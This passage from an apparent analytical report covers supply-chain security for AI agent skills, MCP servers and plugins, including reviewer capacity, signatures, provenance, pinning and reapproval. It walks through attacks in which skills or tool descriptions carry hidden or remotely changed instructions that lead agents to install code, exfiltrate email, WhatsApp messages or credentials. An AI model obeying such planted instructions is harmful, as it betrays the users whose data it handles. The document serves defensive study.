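The bigger difficulty is that skills arrived unevenly. Of the skills listed in June, 26,229 dated from March, or 846 a day, enough to need 74 reviewers. A staff of 31 would have ended that month with about 15,400 new skills unread, more than six weeks' work. Between 22 June and 14 July, the catalogue grew by about 133 skills a day, which 12 reviewers could have handled.

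Even those 12 reviewers would have fallen behind, because net growth doesn't count skills that replaced deleted ones. Xiong and Zhang found that 1,601 of the June skills had disappeared by mid-July. About 4,500 skills must therefore have been added to reach the July total. That is 206 a day, enough work for 18 reviewers.

These figures exclude updates. About 41% of the June listings had more than one version, so reviewers would also have had to read at least 26,900 later versions.

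Another marketplace has grown even faster. Pandey and colleagues cite counts of 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. That would be an increase of nearly 1,900 a day, although some of the added skills may already have existed elsewhere.

### Reviewing popular skills first

A marketplace with few reviewers could start with the skills that most people download. The top 10% of ClawHub's skills account for 46.93% of its downloads. The table combines Xiong and Zhang's figures with the same 30 minutes per skill and a 40-hour week:

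| Skills reviewed, most downloaded first | Number of skills | Weeks of work for one reviewer | Share of downloads covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 652 | 8 | 21.36% |
| Top 10% | 6,518 | 81 | 46.93% |
| Top 25% | 16,294 | 204 | 64.37% |
| Top 50% | 32,588 | 407 | 81.21% |
| All | 65,175 | 815 | 100% |

Downloads on ClawHub are too spread out for reviewers to cover most of them by checking only the most popular tools. One person could review the most downloaded 1% of tools in two months, but even reviewing the top 10% would leave 53% of downloads, or about 33 million, uncovered.

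The table is also too favourable, because it ranks skills by past downloads. A new skill has none, so a marketplace can't know on the first day which ones will become popular. It could instead publish every skill unreviewed and require a review once downloads reach a threshold. The median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads in June. With a threshold of 515, reviewers would read half as many skills, but about 46% of all downloads would still have happened before anyone reviewed the skill.

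A lower limit would protect more people but require more reviews. Google lets unverified hobbyists distribute to at most 50 devices. A similar limit of 50 downloads on ClawHub would send at least half of all skills to review, and probably many more.

### Identity checks, fees and AI reviewers

Checking a publisher's identity is quicker than reading code, and one check can cover several skills. It might have slowed the ClawHavoc campaign, which relied mostly on two accounts. But ClawHub publishers in Pandey and colleagues' sample averaged only 1.7 skills each, so a marketplace of 65,000 skills could still have tens of thousands of publishers to check. The check also doesn't examine the skill, so someone with a real name and no history can still publish a harmful one. A banned publisher may also return under another name.

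A fee could pay for the reviewers. At $60 an hour, for example, each 30-minute review would cost $30. The effect on attackers depends on whether the marketplace charges per account or per skill. A one-time $30 fee per account would have cost the twelve ClawHavoc accounts $360 in total, less than a month's rent for the password-stealing program they distributed. A $30 fee per skill would have cost the account hightower6eu more than $20,000 for its 677 packages.

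A fee per skill would therefore make mass uploads expensive, but an attacker who needed only ten skills would pay $300 and might recover it from a single victim. The fee would also charge volunteers $300 to give away ten useful skills.

AI reviewers could reduce the need for human reviewers the most, because software can read 349 skills a day without a queue. ClawHub already uses three automated scanners, one of them based on a language model. Of the 61,990 skills for which all three gave a definite result, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, or 39%. If people read only the flagged skills, 12 reviewers would be enough instead of 31. The marketplace would then publish the other 61% without human review, which is reasonable only if the scanners rarely miss a dangerous skill. AI also increases the number of submissions, and Apple attributes a surge in submissions to its own store to AI development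 tools.

Longer automated checks would not reveal instructions that a publisher puts on a website after the store approves the tool. Apple has AI systems, paid reviewers and registered developers, and it still had to remove those 59,000 apps.

If a marketplace imposed fees or identity checks, some publishers would leave, as EFF expects will happen on Android. Their skills might remain in use, because installing a skill only means copying a folder. A publisher who can't pay or won't show identification can offer the skill on GitHub instead, where ClawHub's reviewers would never see it. Google can apply its rule outside its own store because certified Android devices will enforce it. To do the same for skills, the makers of agents would have to build them to refuse skills from unregistered publishers, and somebody would have to decide which publishers could register.

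## What does a signature prove about a tool?

A marketplace without enough reviewers can still check where its tools come from, because software can verify a digital signature in about a millisecond without anyone reading the tool. But a signature is evidence only of a file's origin, and the strength of that evidence depends on who could have used the publisher's keys or accounts. Package registries have tried most of the methods that agent marketplaces are considering.

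### Hashes, signatures and certificates

SHA-256, the usual way to compute a file's hash, produces a 64-character string that changes completely if one comma in a SKILL.md file changes. A user who knows the correct hash can check a download by computing its hash and comparing the two. But if a website lists the hash beside the download, an attacker who controls the site can replace both.

A digital signature doesn't depend on the website. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Signing and checking then take three steps:

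1. The publisher's software computes the file's hash, h.
2. It uses the private key to compute a signature, s = Sign(private key, h), and distributes s with the file.
3. The user's software computes the hash of the file it received and runs Verify(public key, h, s). The result is "true" only if the matching private key produced s for that hash.

An attacker without the private key can't make a valid signature for an altered file. But anyone can create a key pair and call it "Slack", so the user also needs to know whose public key it is. A company called a certificate authority checks the publisher's identity, often from business records, and signs a code-signing certificate that connects the publisher's name to its public key. Windows and macOS come with a list of authorities they accept. An authority can revoke a certificate, but it does not examine the software that the publisher signs.

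### Short-lived keys and build records

A developer with a traditional certificate has to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces that key with a login:

1. The publisher, or an automated build, logs in through an account such as GitHub's.
2. The signing software creates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account for ten minutes.
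3. The software signs the file, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.

Anyone can search this transparency log, and its operator can't alter or delete an entry without being detected. A developer who monitors the log can therefore spot a signature that someone else made in their name.

Provenance is evidence of how someone built a file. A build service such as GitHub Actions downloads a project's source code and follows a script, called a workflow, to produce the package. It then signs a statement that lists the package's hash, the source repository and the workflow. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for this process. According to SLSA (2026), Level 2 prevents an attacker from forging provenance for a repository they don't control. Level 3 also requires the build service to stop builds from influencing one another or accessing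 its signing credentials.

With trusted publishing, a project tells the registry which workflow may upload its packages. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived token, which the registry accepts in place of a password. The project no longer has to store a long-lived token that someone could steal.

| Check | What a valid result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
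| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed | Who made the file, and whether the hash is the right one |
| Signature | The holder of a certain private key signed exactly this file | Who holds the key |
| Certificate | An authority accepted that the key belonged to the named publisher | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the key |
| Sigstore signature | Someone with access to a certain account signed the file at a certain time | Whether that person was the account's owner |
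| SLSA provenance | A certain build service made the file from a certain repository, using a certain workflow | Whether the source code was harmless and the workflow free of tampering |
| Trusted publishing | The upload came from the workflow the project had registered | Who caused the workflow to run, and what it built |

### Signed malware on Windows

Attackers have been signing Windows malware for years. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, installed drivers with valid signatures because its makers had obtained signing keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron.

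In *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș (2017) studied how ordinary criminals used signed malware. They found 325 malware samples with signatures, of which 189 verified correctly. Those 189 used 111 certificates, and certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of those certificates by the time of the study. The other 136 samples had malformed signatures, but even a bad signature could help malware avoid detection. When the researchers copied signatures from legitimate programs onto known malware, 34 antivirus products missed some of the samples. The researchers deliberately looked for abuse, so their numbers don't show how common signed malware was.

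Industry rules for certificate authorities have since made code-signing keys harder to steal. From June 2023, publishers have had to keep them in certified hardware, which signs files without revealing the key. New certificates issued since March 2026 are valid for at most 460 days, down from 39 months. Neither change stops a criminal from setting up a company and buying a certificate in its name. The distributors of the Mac malware Shlayer likewise needed only a new name to get a certificate.

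### Event-stream, xz and Shai-Hulud

In 2018 Dominic Tarr, who had written the npm package event-stream but no longer used it, gave publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The volunteer added a second package, flatmap-stream, containing code that stole from users of the Copay bitcoin wallet. Signing would not have prevented the theft, because the volunteer was authorized to publish and could have signed with an accepted key.

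Provenance might have exposed the theft sooner. The harmful code was in the flatmap-stream package on npm but not in its public source repository, so a package built from that repository wouldn't have contained it. The attacker would have had to add the code to the repository, where anyone could have read it.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending useful improvements to xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include, and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of some servers through SSH, the standard remote-login service. The signatures on those releases were valid because Jia Tan was entitled to sign them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

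Here too, provenance would have blocked one way of delivering the backdoor, because a script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the repository. But the rest of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as test files, and nobody had noticed. A maintainer who could add those files could probably have added the script too. Provenance would have given others a better chance of finding the backdoor, but it wouldn't have reliably stopped a patient insider.

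Stolen credentials are easier to defend against. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm infected more than 500 npm packages. It searched developers' machines for npm publishing tokens and used them to release infected versions of the victims' other packages. An attacker with a stolen npm token can upload a package, but the token alone can't produce provenance from the project's own workflow. An installer that required this provenance would have rejected the infected releases, but few users could have applied that rule because most npm packages had no provenance. Trusted publishing would have given stronger protection, because it leaves no long-lived npm token to steal.

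### Malware with valid provenance

In 2026 attackers took over the build workflows themselves. TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, already used trusted publishing and signed provenance. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, and according to VentureBeat, all 84 had valid provenance.

According to GitLab's advisory, the attackers exploited a badly configured workflow, tampered with a cache of build files and took a short-lived token from the build machine's memory, so they didn't need to steal an npm password. Security researchers quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that a compromised workflow can publish every package tied to its repository, which helps explain how one break-in affected 42 packages. TanStack wrote, in an account quoted by AppSec Santa (2026), that trusted publishing "has no per-publish review". TanStack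 learned of the attack from outside researchers and has since removed the unsafe workflow patterns and tightened its publishing controls.

SLSA replied that its Level 3 rules require separate caches, so a build service that followed them would have blocked the attack's main route. Yet VentureBeat reports that the malicious packages carried Level 3 provenance. If both are right, the build service broke a Level 3 rule, and a user who checked only the packages' Level 3 label would not have learned that the cache was shared.

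SLSA also recommends that users require a particular builder rather than accept any valid provenance. That works well against a stolen npm token, since the attacker would be publishing from somewhere unexpected. It helps much less when malicious code runs inside the project's usual release workflow.

The ChainDrop worm in August was probably the most serious npm compromise of the year. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that it infected more than 430 packages. It began when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. They added malicious files to the source code and immediately made a new release, which GitHub Actions built and signed as usual.

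The worm spread to many other packages by a different route. Microsoft found that many infected versions had no matching change in the source code, because the worm had used stolen npm tokens to alter the packages and upload them directly. A strict provenance check could have caught those versions, but it would have accepted the infected version of keyv.

The technology company Databricks found that the most downloaded packages hit by ChainDrop had been published through compromised build systems, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. Provenance checks would therefore probably have stopped more of the less popular packages than the most popular ones.

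Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads. The download figures are monthly snapshots for each package, so they probably include many downloads of clean versions. Even so, they suggest that checks on new publishers miss the cases that put the most people at risk. In most takeovers, the attackers used a legitimate account and left the package's ownership records unchanged.

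Several smaller attacks also produced malware with valid provenance. In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to bypass code review and publish at least 32 infected packages. Unit 42 notes that the packages' provenance was accurate because Red Hat's own build system had made them. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten infected versions of one package in August, also with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another compromised package in September.

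npm now offers a way to put a person back into the process. With staged publishing, which The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes, a finished package waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. An attacker who controls only the workflow can't complete that step. A hurried maintainer might still approve a bad release without reading it, and Jia Tan could simply have approved the xz backdoor.

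A post on the blog Adventures in Nodeland proposes that two maintainers approve each release of the most downloaded 0.1% of packages. This would have made the xz attack harder, since the attacker, Jia Tan, would have needed another maintainer's approval. But many important packages have only one maintainer, and the post concedes that strictly requiring two approvals might seem impossible for them.

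### Signed tool descriptions

The ChainDrop worm could also add settings files for the AI agent Claude Code and the editor VS Code to a developer's projects, so that opening a project would start the malware again. Unit 42 found that only the VS Code route worked in the sample it analysed. A package's signature doesn't cover these files, because they belong to the developer's project.

MCP's standard tool descriptions have no signatures either. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding them through an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The publisher signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, inputs, version and permissions. The agent's application verifies the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. Once the user approves the tool, the application stores a hash of the definition and asks for approval again if the definition changes, even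 if the version number stays the same.

Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a malicious tool called SecureDocs Scanner, which copies the name and description of a real product from a company called TrustedSoft. The attacker can't sign the copy with TrustedSoft's key, but the agent's application can detect this only if it already knows which key belongs to TrustedSoft. The researchers suggest including publishers' keys in the application or getting them from a trusted registry. Alternatively, a login service could approve publishers and withdraw approval from any that become untrustworthy.

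Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean this kind of impersonation, so their claim that ETDI prevents tool poisoning applies only to that meaning. ETDI doesn't prevent the more common kind, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions, because a malicious publisher can sign that description too.

Signing a tool's description also doesn't prevent the code behind it from changing. Suppose a remote translation service starts keeping a copy of every document it receives. Its name, description, inputs and outputs stay the same, so the old signature remains valid. The signed definition can include a hash of the service's interface, the formal list of its operations and data formats, but that hash would stay the same too because keeping copies doesn't change the interface.

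Bhatt and colleagues require publishers to issue a new signed version whenever a tool's functions change. The operator has no way to enforce this on a remote server, since only the provider can see the code. With a local server, the publisher can sign the program itself, and the user's machine can check the exact file it runs. (Whether users should then accept the publisher's next version is a separate problem.)

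Even when ETDI works, publishers have to manage keys and applications have to support the format. Users also have to read repeated approval requests, which Bhatt and colleagues recognise could become a burden. They have published a working prototype, but they argue for ETDI's security by reasoning through attacks and don't measure how well it stops them.

### Identity for every participant

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends identity checks beyond publishers. It proposes a secure variant of MCP with a registry of verified users, agents, tools and servers. The two sides of a connection authenticate each other, and each operation carries a record of who requested it and on whose behalf. An audit log stores the important actions.

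A server with broad access could use the record of who made each request to avoid becoming a confused deputy. Investigators could also trace which tool took part in a theft. But somebody would have to run the registry and decide whom to admit, and a verified server could still misuse the data it receives. Hou and colleagues support their design with worked examples and a list of the threats each part addresses.

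The official MCP registry uses a simpler identity check, proof of ownership. It ties each server to a namespace, the part of the name that identifies the owner, so a stranger can't publish under a company's domain. Users benefit only if they know which domain to expect and look for it. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for Postmark, an email service, that secretly copied every message it sent to an attacker. A namespace check could have shown that the server didn't come from Postmark, but not that it was copying the mail.

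### Signed skills and skill cards

According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the company signs the whole folder of each skill it releases, including SKILL.md, scripts and any supporting files. Strict verification fails if someone adds a file later, though users can turn off that part of the check. NVIDIA tells users to download its root certificate, which the check relies on, from its public skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over that repository might be able to replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would be better protected.

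Each skill also comes with a skill card, which NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* describes as a record of the skill's owner, intended use, risks and outputs. The card can help an operator notice that a skill requests more access than its purpose requires. But the publisher writes the card, and the signature shows only that nobody has changed it since NVIDIA signed it.

Most skills on ClawHub give a conventional code check little to examine. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) collected 67,453 of them on 31 May 2026. Only about 20% included any file besides SKILL.md, and about 10% included code. For a skill with only SKILL.md, a signature would protect the instructions from alteration, whatever they were. ClawHub had proposed signing at that point but hadn't introduced it.

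The money-radar skill shows how signed text could still mislead a model. Its publisher could have honestly signed every file in the folder, then changed the list of referral links kept outside the folder every day without invalidating the signature. The model doesn't treat signed instructions as more truthful unless someone builds the agent to do so, and building it that way would make a dishonest publisher's signed skill more dangerous.

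### What signatures make possible

People who defend signing usually don't claim that it proves a tool is safe. NVIDIA, for example, states in its instructions that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." It scans and reviews a skill before signing it, so a valid signature shows that the user has the same files that NVIDIA checked. Without a signature, an attacker could replace the skill after the scan, and the clean result would not apply to the replacement.

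Signatures also help after an attack. Unit 42 advises investigators to check the workflow named in a package's provenance and its entry in the public log, as well as whether the signature is valid. If a workflow was compromised for an hour, they can search the log for what it signed in that hour. Revoking the short-lived certificates does little because they have usually expired by then, so registries and users have to block the affected files or stop accepting that workflow.

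Whoever ran the account hightower6eu in the ClawHavoc campaign could easily have signed all its malicious packages. If they had, agents that checked signatures could have refused everything from that account once Koi exposed the campaign, including copies already on users' machines. The attackers could then have returned with another week-old GitHub account. Blocking a publisher sets an attacker back more when the identity took longer to build, as with Jia Tan's, which took two years of work on xz.

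## What happens when an approved tool changes?

Publishers keep changing their tools after review, so an approval is evidence only about the version the reviewer saw. NVIDIA's signature, for example, links a clean scan to one exact set of files.

### How an approval goes out of date

Suppose a publisher offers a plugin called Invoice Filer, which contains a skill and a local MCP server. A company reviews it and puts its name on the allow-list:

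| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The publisher releases version 1.0. |
| 9 March | The company's security team reads every file, finds nothing wrong and approves the plugin. |
| 10 March | Forty employees install it. |
| 14 May | The publisher sells the project. |
| 3 June | The buyer releases version 1.1, which sends a copy of every invoice to an outside server. The employees' agents update overnight. |
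| 20 June | A researcher reports the copying. |
| 21 June | The marketplace removes the plugin. |
| 24 June | The company deletes the plugin from its machines. |

The security team made no mistake when it approved version 1.0 on 9 March, but 86 days later the publisher's successor released something else under the same name. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the tool in use is no longer the one that was checked. The leak continued for three days after the tool was removed from the marketplace, because the forty installed copies kept running.

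An approved tool can change in four ways:

- Its publisher releases a harmful update.
- Someone else gains control of it, by buying it or by taking over the publisher's account or repository, and then changes it.
- Its files stay the same, but they tell the agent to fetch text or code from a website, and the website changes.
- It runs on a remote server, and the provider changes what the server does or answers.

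An operator can detect a new version by comparing the installed files with the approved ones, but this won't detect a change made on somebody else's website or server.

### Browser extensions that turned harmful

Browser extensions have the longest record of tools changing after approval. Chrome checks for new versions every few hours and normally installs them without asking the user, so one bad release can reach nearly all of an extension's users within a day or two.

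| Extension | Users | Who made the harmful change | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender | Over 2 million | A buyer, in October 2020 | About four months |
| Cyberhaven | About 400,000 | Attackers who had tricked an employee, in December 2024 | About 25 hours |
| Clean Master and four others (ShadyPanda) | About 300,000 | The publisher, in mid-2024 | Roughly a year or more |

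The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending idle tabs. Its developer, Dean Oemcke, sold it to an unknown buyer in June 2020. That October the buyer released a version that loaded scripts from an outside server. The project's public repository had no matching release, so people who read the source code there would have missed the change. After users complained, the buyer removed the scripts but kept control of the extension. Google removed it from the store in February 2021 and disabled installed copies.

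Cyberhaven sells software that stops company data from leaking. On 24 December 2024, one of its employees received an email that appeared to come from Google's extension store and threatened to remove the company's browser extension. A link in the email led to a real Google page, where the employee unknowingly gave the attackers' app permission to publish new versions of the extension. The attackers didn't need the employee's password, and a second login factor didn't stop them. Their version passed Google's review and stole login sessions, mainly to get into Facebook advertising accounts. The same campaign affected about 35 extensions with some 2.6 million users in total.

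Koi, the firm that exposed ClawHavoc, gave the name ShadyPanda to a group that published useful extensions for years before turning some of them against their users. Clean Master, the largest of the five in the table, had about 200,000 users, and Google had marked it as featured and verified. In mid-2024 an update let the group run any code it liked in the users' browsers. Koi also linked the group to five extensions for Microsoft's Edge browser, with about 4 million users, that collected browsing data. Those were still available when Koi published its findings in December 2025. Even if the group had planned all this from the start, nobody inspecting Clean Master in 2019 could have found code that the group added in 2024.

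The Cyberhaven attack probably ended so much sooner because the extension's publisher was honest. Cyberhaven's staff noticed the bad version and had every reason to remove it. The Great Suspender's buyer and ShadyPanda controlled their own extensions, so outsiders had to discover the change and persuade the stores to act.

### Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code

Google responded to extensions like the altered Great Suspender by banning remotely hosted code. Its newer extension rules, Manifest V3, require all of an extension's code to be in the package that the publisher submits for review. Google made these rules compulsory for new extensions in January 2022 and disabled the remaining extensions built under the older rules in Chrome in 2025. The ban has a few exceptions, such as extensions that manage scripts the user chooses to install.

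The ban closed the easiest route, which was for an extension to load a script from its publisher's server and run it. Reviewers and outside researchers can therefore at least obtain the code they need to examine.

But a publisher can still put harmful code in an update, as the Cyberhaven attackers did. Google also lets extensions fetch data, because some, such as weather extensions, need it to work. A publisher can hide a harmful function in the package and use fetched data to switch it on after the review, much as the fake ad managers did in Apple's store.

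According to Koi, Clean Master went further by including its own JavaScript interpreter, a program that reads commands and carries them out. The browser treated the downloaded commands as data, but the interpreter ran them as code. Google's policy forbids using interpreters to run complex remote commands, but the store can enforce this only if a reviewer recognises the interpreter.

The distinction between code and data is even weaker for agents, because a web page can change what a skill does without containing any code.

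### The email server that changed one line

The unofficial Postmark server that secretly copied users' emails worked as described for its first fifteen versions. Someone with no connection to Postmark had published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that put the publisher's address in the BCC field of every message. When an agent used it to send a password reset or an invoice, the publisher could receive a copy.

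Koi reported the change on 25 September, eight days later. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using it, but this assumed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use. The publisher then deleted the package from npm, but installed copies kept running.

The server's name and the description the model read could stay the same, because the task was still to send an email. A company that had carefully reviewed and approved version 1.0.15 would have had good reason to trust it. But if the company's launch command fetched the latest version from npm, that review would not have protected the company from the next release.

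### AIR's test skill

In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed that an attacker doesn't need to release a new version. AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage and presented it as a way to design a web page after a short interview about the user's brand. The skill used Stitch, a real design tool from Google. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraced the test and separated AIR's claims from what others could check.

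The skill instructed the agent to consult the tool's online documentation, treat it as authoritative, install anything missing and avoid troubling the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new and fast-changing product. But the documentation link led to a website controlled by AIR instead of Google's, so AIR could rewrite the page at any time.

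*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR promoted the skill through a popular marketplace and an Instagram advertisement, then changed the page. The new instructions only collected the user's email address, according to The Hacker News (2026).

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but AIR is the only source for that number. In a later post, AIR says it "seized control" of those agents. That overstates a test that collected email addresses, but the access was real, since the same page could have contained more harmful instructions for agents to run. On 23 September, three months after AIR had explained the trick, Hoppe found the skill's file still available in a public GitHub collection.

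Programmers have long known not to run a downloaded script without reading it. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a new form of this mistake that arises when agents have shell access. AIR's page could contain ordinary prose, which the agent would turn into commands.

A marketplace could copy Chrome's rule and require every instruction to be inside the skill's folder. That would have kept out AIR's test skill and money-radar, which downloaded its list of paid links. Honest authors would then have to copy the documentation into the folder and keep it up to date. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because an agent allowed to read web pages for facts can find instructions there too. More simply, the reviewer could open every link and find out who owns the website. In AIR's test, that could have revealed that the documentation wasn't Google's.

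### Skills whose repositories change hands

Some marketplaces don't store the skills they list. ClawHub keeps its own copies, but Skills.sh, a large marketplace run by the web-hosting company Vercel, sends the user's agent to the publisher's GitHub repository. The publisher can change a skill there without uploading anything to the marketplace, and so can anyone who takes over the repository's address.

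When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, but in some cases a stranger can register the old name and recreate the repository. The marketplace's link then leads to the stranger's files. GitHub prevents this for popular repositories by retiring their names.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 skills that an attacker could take over this way because they depended on seven vulnerable repositories. Most of the skills had few users. Those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The researchers registered the old account names to keep attackers out. They had to do this by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars (public marks of approval from GitHub users), so the full number was probably higher.

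AIR's *Plugin4Shell* later reported a much larger total, saying that 925 skills in use "were hijacked" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR presents this as a demonstration of the method, so the figure is best read as the number of skills that someone could have taken over, rather than the number actually stolen.

Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces store fixed copies of skills, as ClawHub does. Someone who takes over a skill's old address then can't change what users receive. A fixed copy doesn't protect against someone who has the publisher's login, because they can release a new version through the marketplace.

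Criminals do use stolen access in this way. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times, describes a campaign that AIR named TrojanPony. Attackers published infected copies of popular coding skills to steal developers' GitHub tokens. In November they used stolen access to put malware into 20 of one developer's repositories, including a programming tutorial with about 3,300 stars. GitHub removed the accounts that had started the campaign, but AIR still found 413 infected copies of the repositories in other accounts.

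### Cloned skills that waited

In another campaign on Skills.sh, attackers copied existing skills under slightly misspelled names and left the copies harmless while people installed them. They later added instructions telling agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them away. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells agent security, reported the campaign in August 2026.

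TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million installations of one family of these skills. That figure counts installations, not people, and probably includes many from before the change. Zenity could not say how many users had lost credentials. It found hundreds of empty package names that it believes the attackers had reserved for later.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Users who had already installed them still had to delete them by hand. Google could disable The Great Suspender in every browser because Chrome checks a central list of banned extensions. A marketplace that only links to skills has no similar way to disable installed copies, because each skill is a folder on the user's disk.

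### When a pin didn't hold

The usual defence against a changed tool is pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact version. A plugin marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit, a snapshot of its repository identified by a 40-character hash. Once someone has reviewed that snapshot, the agent should install only those files.

On 17 September 2026, AIR published a flaw in this process that it named Plugin4Shell. It affected the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned snapshot but didn't check that the code it received was that snapshot. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the agent's records still showed the approved hash. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent that updates plugins automatically could install the new code without any action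 by the user.

This can happen even if the marketplace and its reviewers do everything correctly, so the fix has to be in the agent. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a single added line that compares the files the agent received with the pin and stops if they differ.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Status |
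|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified in August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the program |

GitHub added the option to pin a plugin to an exact commit in version 1.0.70 of Copilot's command-line program, and its documentation says that later changes to the repository don't affect a pinned plugin. But with the check missing, that protection depends on the repository's owner being honest. Until there is a fix, a company can restrict who may add plugin sources and keep track of who controls the repositories behind them.

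AIR has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons. Its announcement says that customers using them were unaffected. OpenAI's public list of changes also supports the existence of the flaw, since it includes a change that verifies pinned plugins. But AIR exaggerates when it calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, because Holzbauer and colleagues had described the takeover of marketplace links months earlier.

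### Pinning and late security fixes

A working pin would have stopped postmark-mcp, because a company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would never have received version 1.0.16. It would also have protected anyone who pinned one of Zenity's cloned skills before the change. Many plugins lack this protection. Red Hat (2026) warns that a user who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plugin gets whatever is in the repository's main branch at that moment.

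A pin covers only the files it identifies. AIR's test skill could have kept the same hash, because the harmful text was on a website. A pinned plugin may also start an MCP server with a command that downloads the server's latest version. Red Hat describes chains in which a skill calls a command, the command runs a script and the script contacts a server, even though the user approved only the plugin. The operator has to pin every link in such a chain, but some may be remote services that nobody can pin.

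The main drawback of pinning is that it blocks good updates as well as bad ones. In July 2025 researchers at the software company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote MCP servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. A company that had reviewed and pinned version 0.1.15 would have stayed vulnerable until someone approved the new one, while a user with automatic updates could have been safe the same day without reviewing anything.

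Most updates come from honest publishers, so a company that pins its tools and then forgets them will accumulate known flaws. Pinning makes sense only if someone has the job of watching for new releases and deciding promptly whether to approve them.

Plugin4Shell shows that even this can fail. Digital Matters found that the Claude Code release containing the fix had nine notes, on topics such as dropped connections and scrolling, and that none mentioned the pin check. A company relying on those notes would have had no reason to treat the update as urgent.

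### Reading what changed

A reviewer who already knows version 1.0 can check version 1.1 by reading only what changed. In postmark-mcp, the change that mattered was one line containing a stranger's email address. Skills suit this method because most consist of a single text file.

A company with 30 tools that each change twice a month would have 60 updates to read. If each takes 15 minutes, that is 15 hours of work a month. A company can spare that time, but most people with a personal agent can't. The time grows quickly if an update also brings in new versions of other packages, since a harmful line may be in one of those.

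The reviewer also has to compare the files that users will install. Anyone who followed The Great Suspender's public repository would have seen no new release. A publisher who expects a review can spread a change over several innocent-looking updates, or compress the code until people can hardly read it.

### Asking for consent again

Another remedy is to require the user's approval again whenever a tool changes. In August 2025 the security company Check Point disclosed that Cursor, an AI code editor, had required users to approve an MCP server's settings only once. Anyone who could edit those settings later, for example in a shared project, could replace the approved command with a harmful one. Cursor now requires approval again after any change to the settings.

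Asking the user for consent again works best when the change is in something they can see. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an MCP server that first offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool. The server later changed the tool's description to include hidden instructions, which made the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker. An application that compared the two descriptions could have stopped and displayed the new one.

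The same comparison would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, which was only in the code. Chrome has a similar limit: it prompts users again if an update needs important new permissions, but an extension that can already read every web page can start stealing data from those pages without new permissions.

Frequent approval requests also make people less careful. If every corrected spelling mistake in a description produces a warning, users will probably be in the habit of clicking "allow" by the time an important warning appears. An operator could show every change to the security team and ask employees only when a tool requests new access.

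### Waiting before updating

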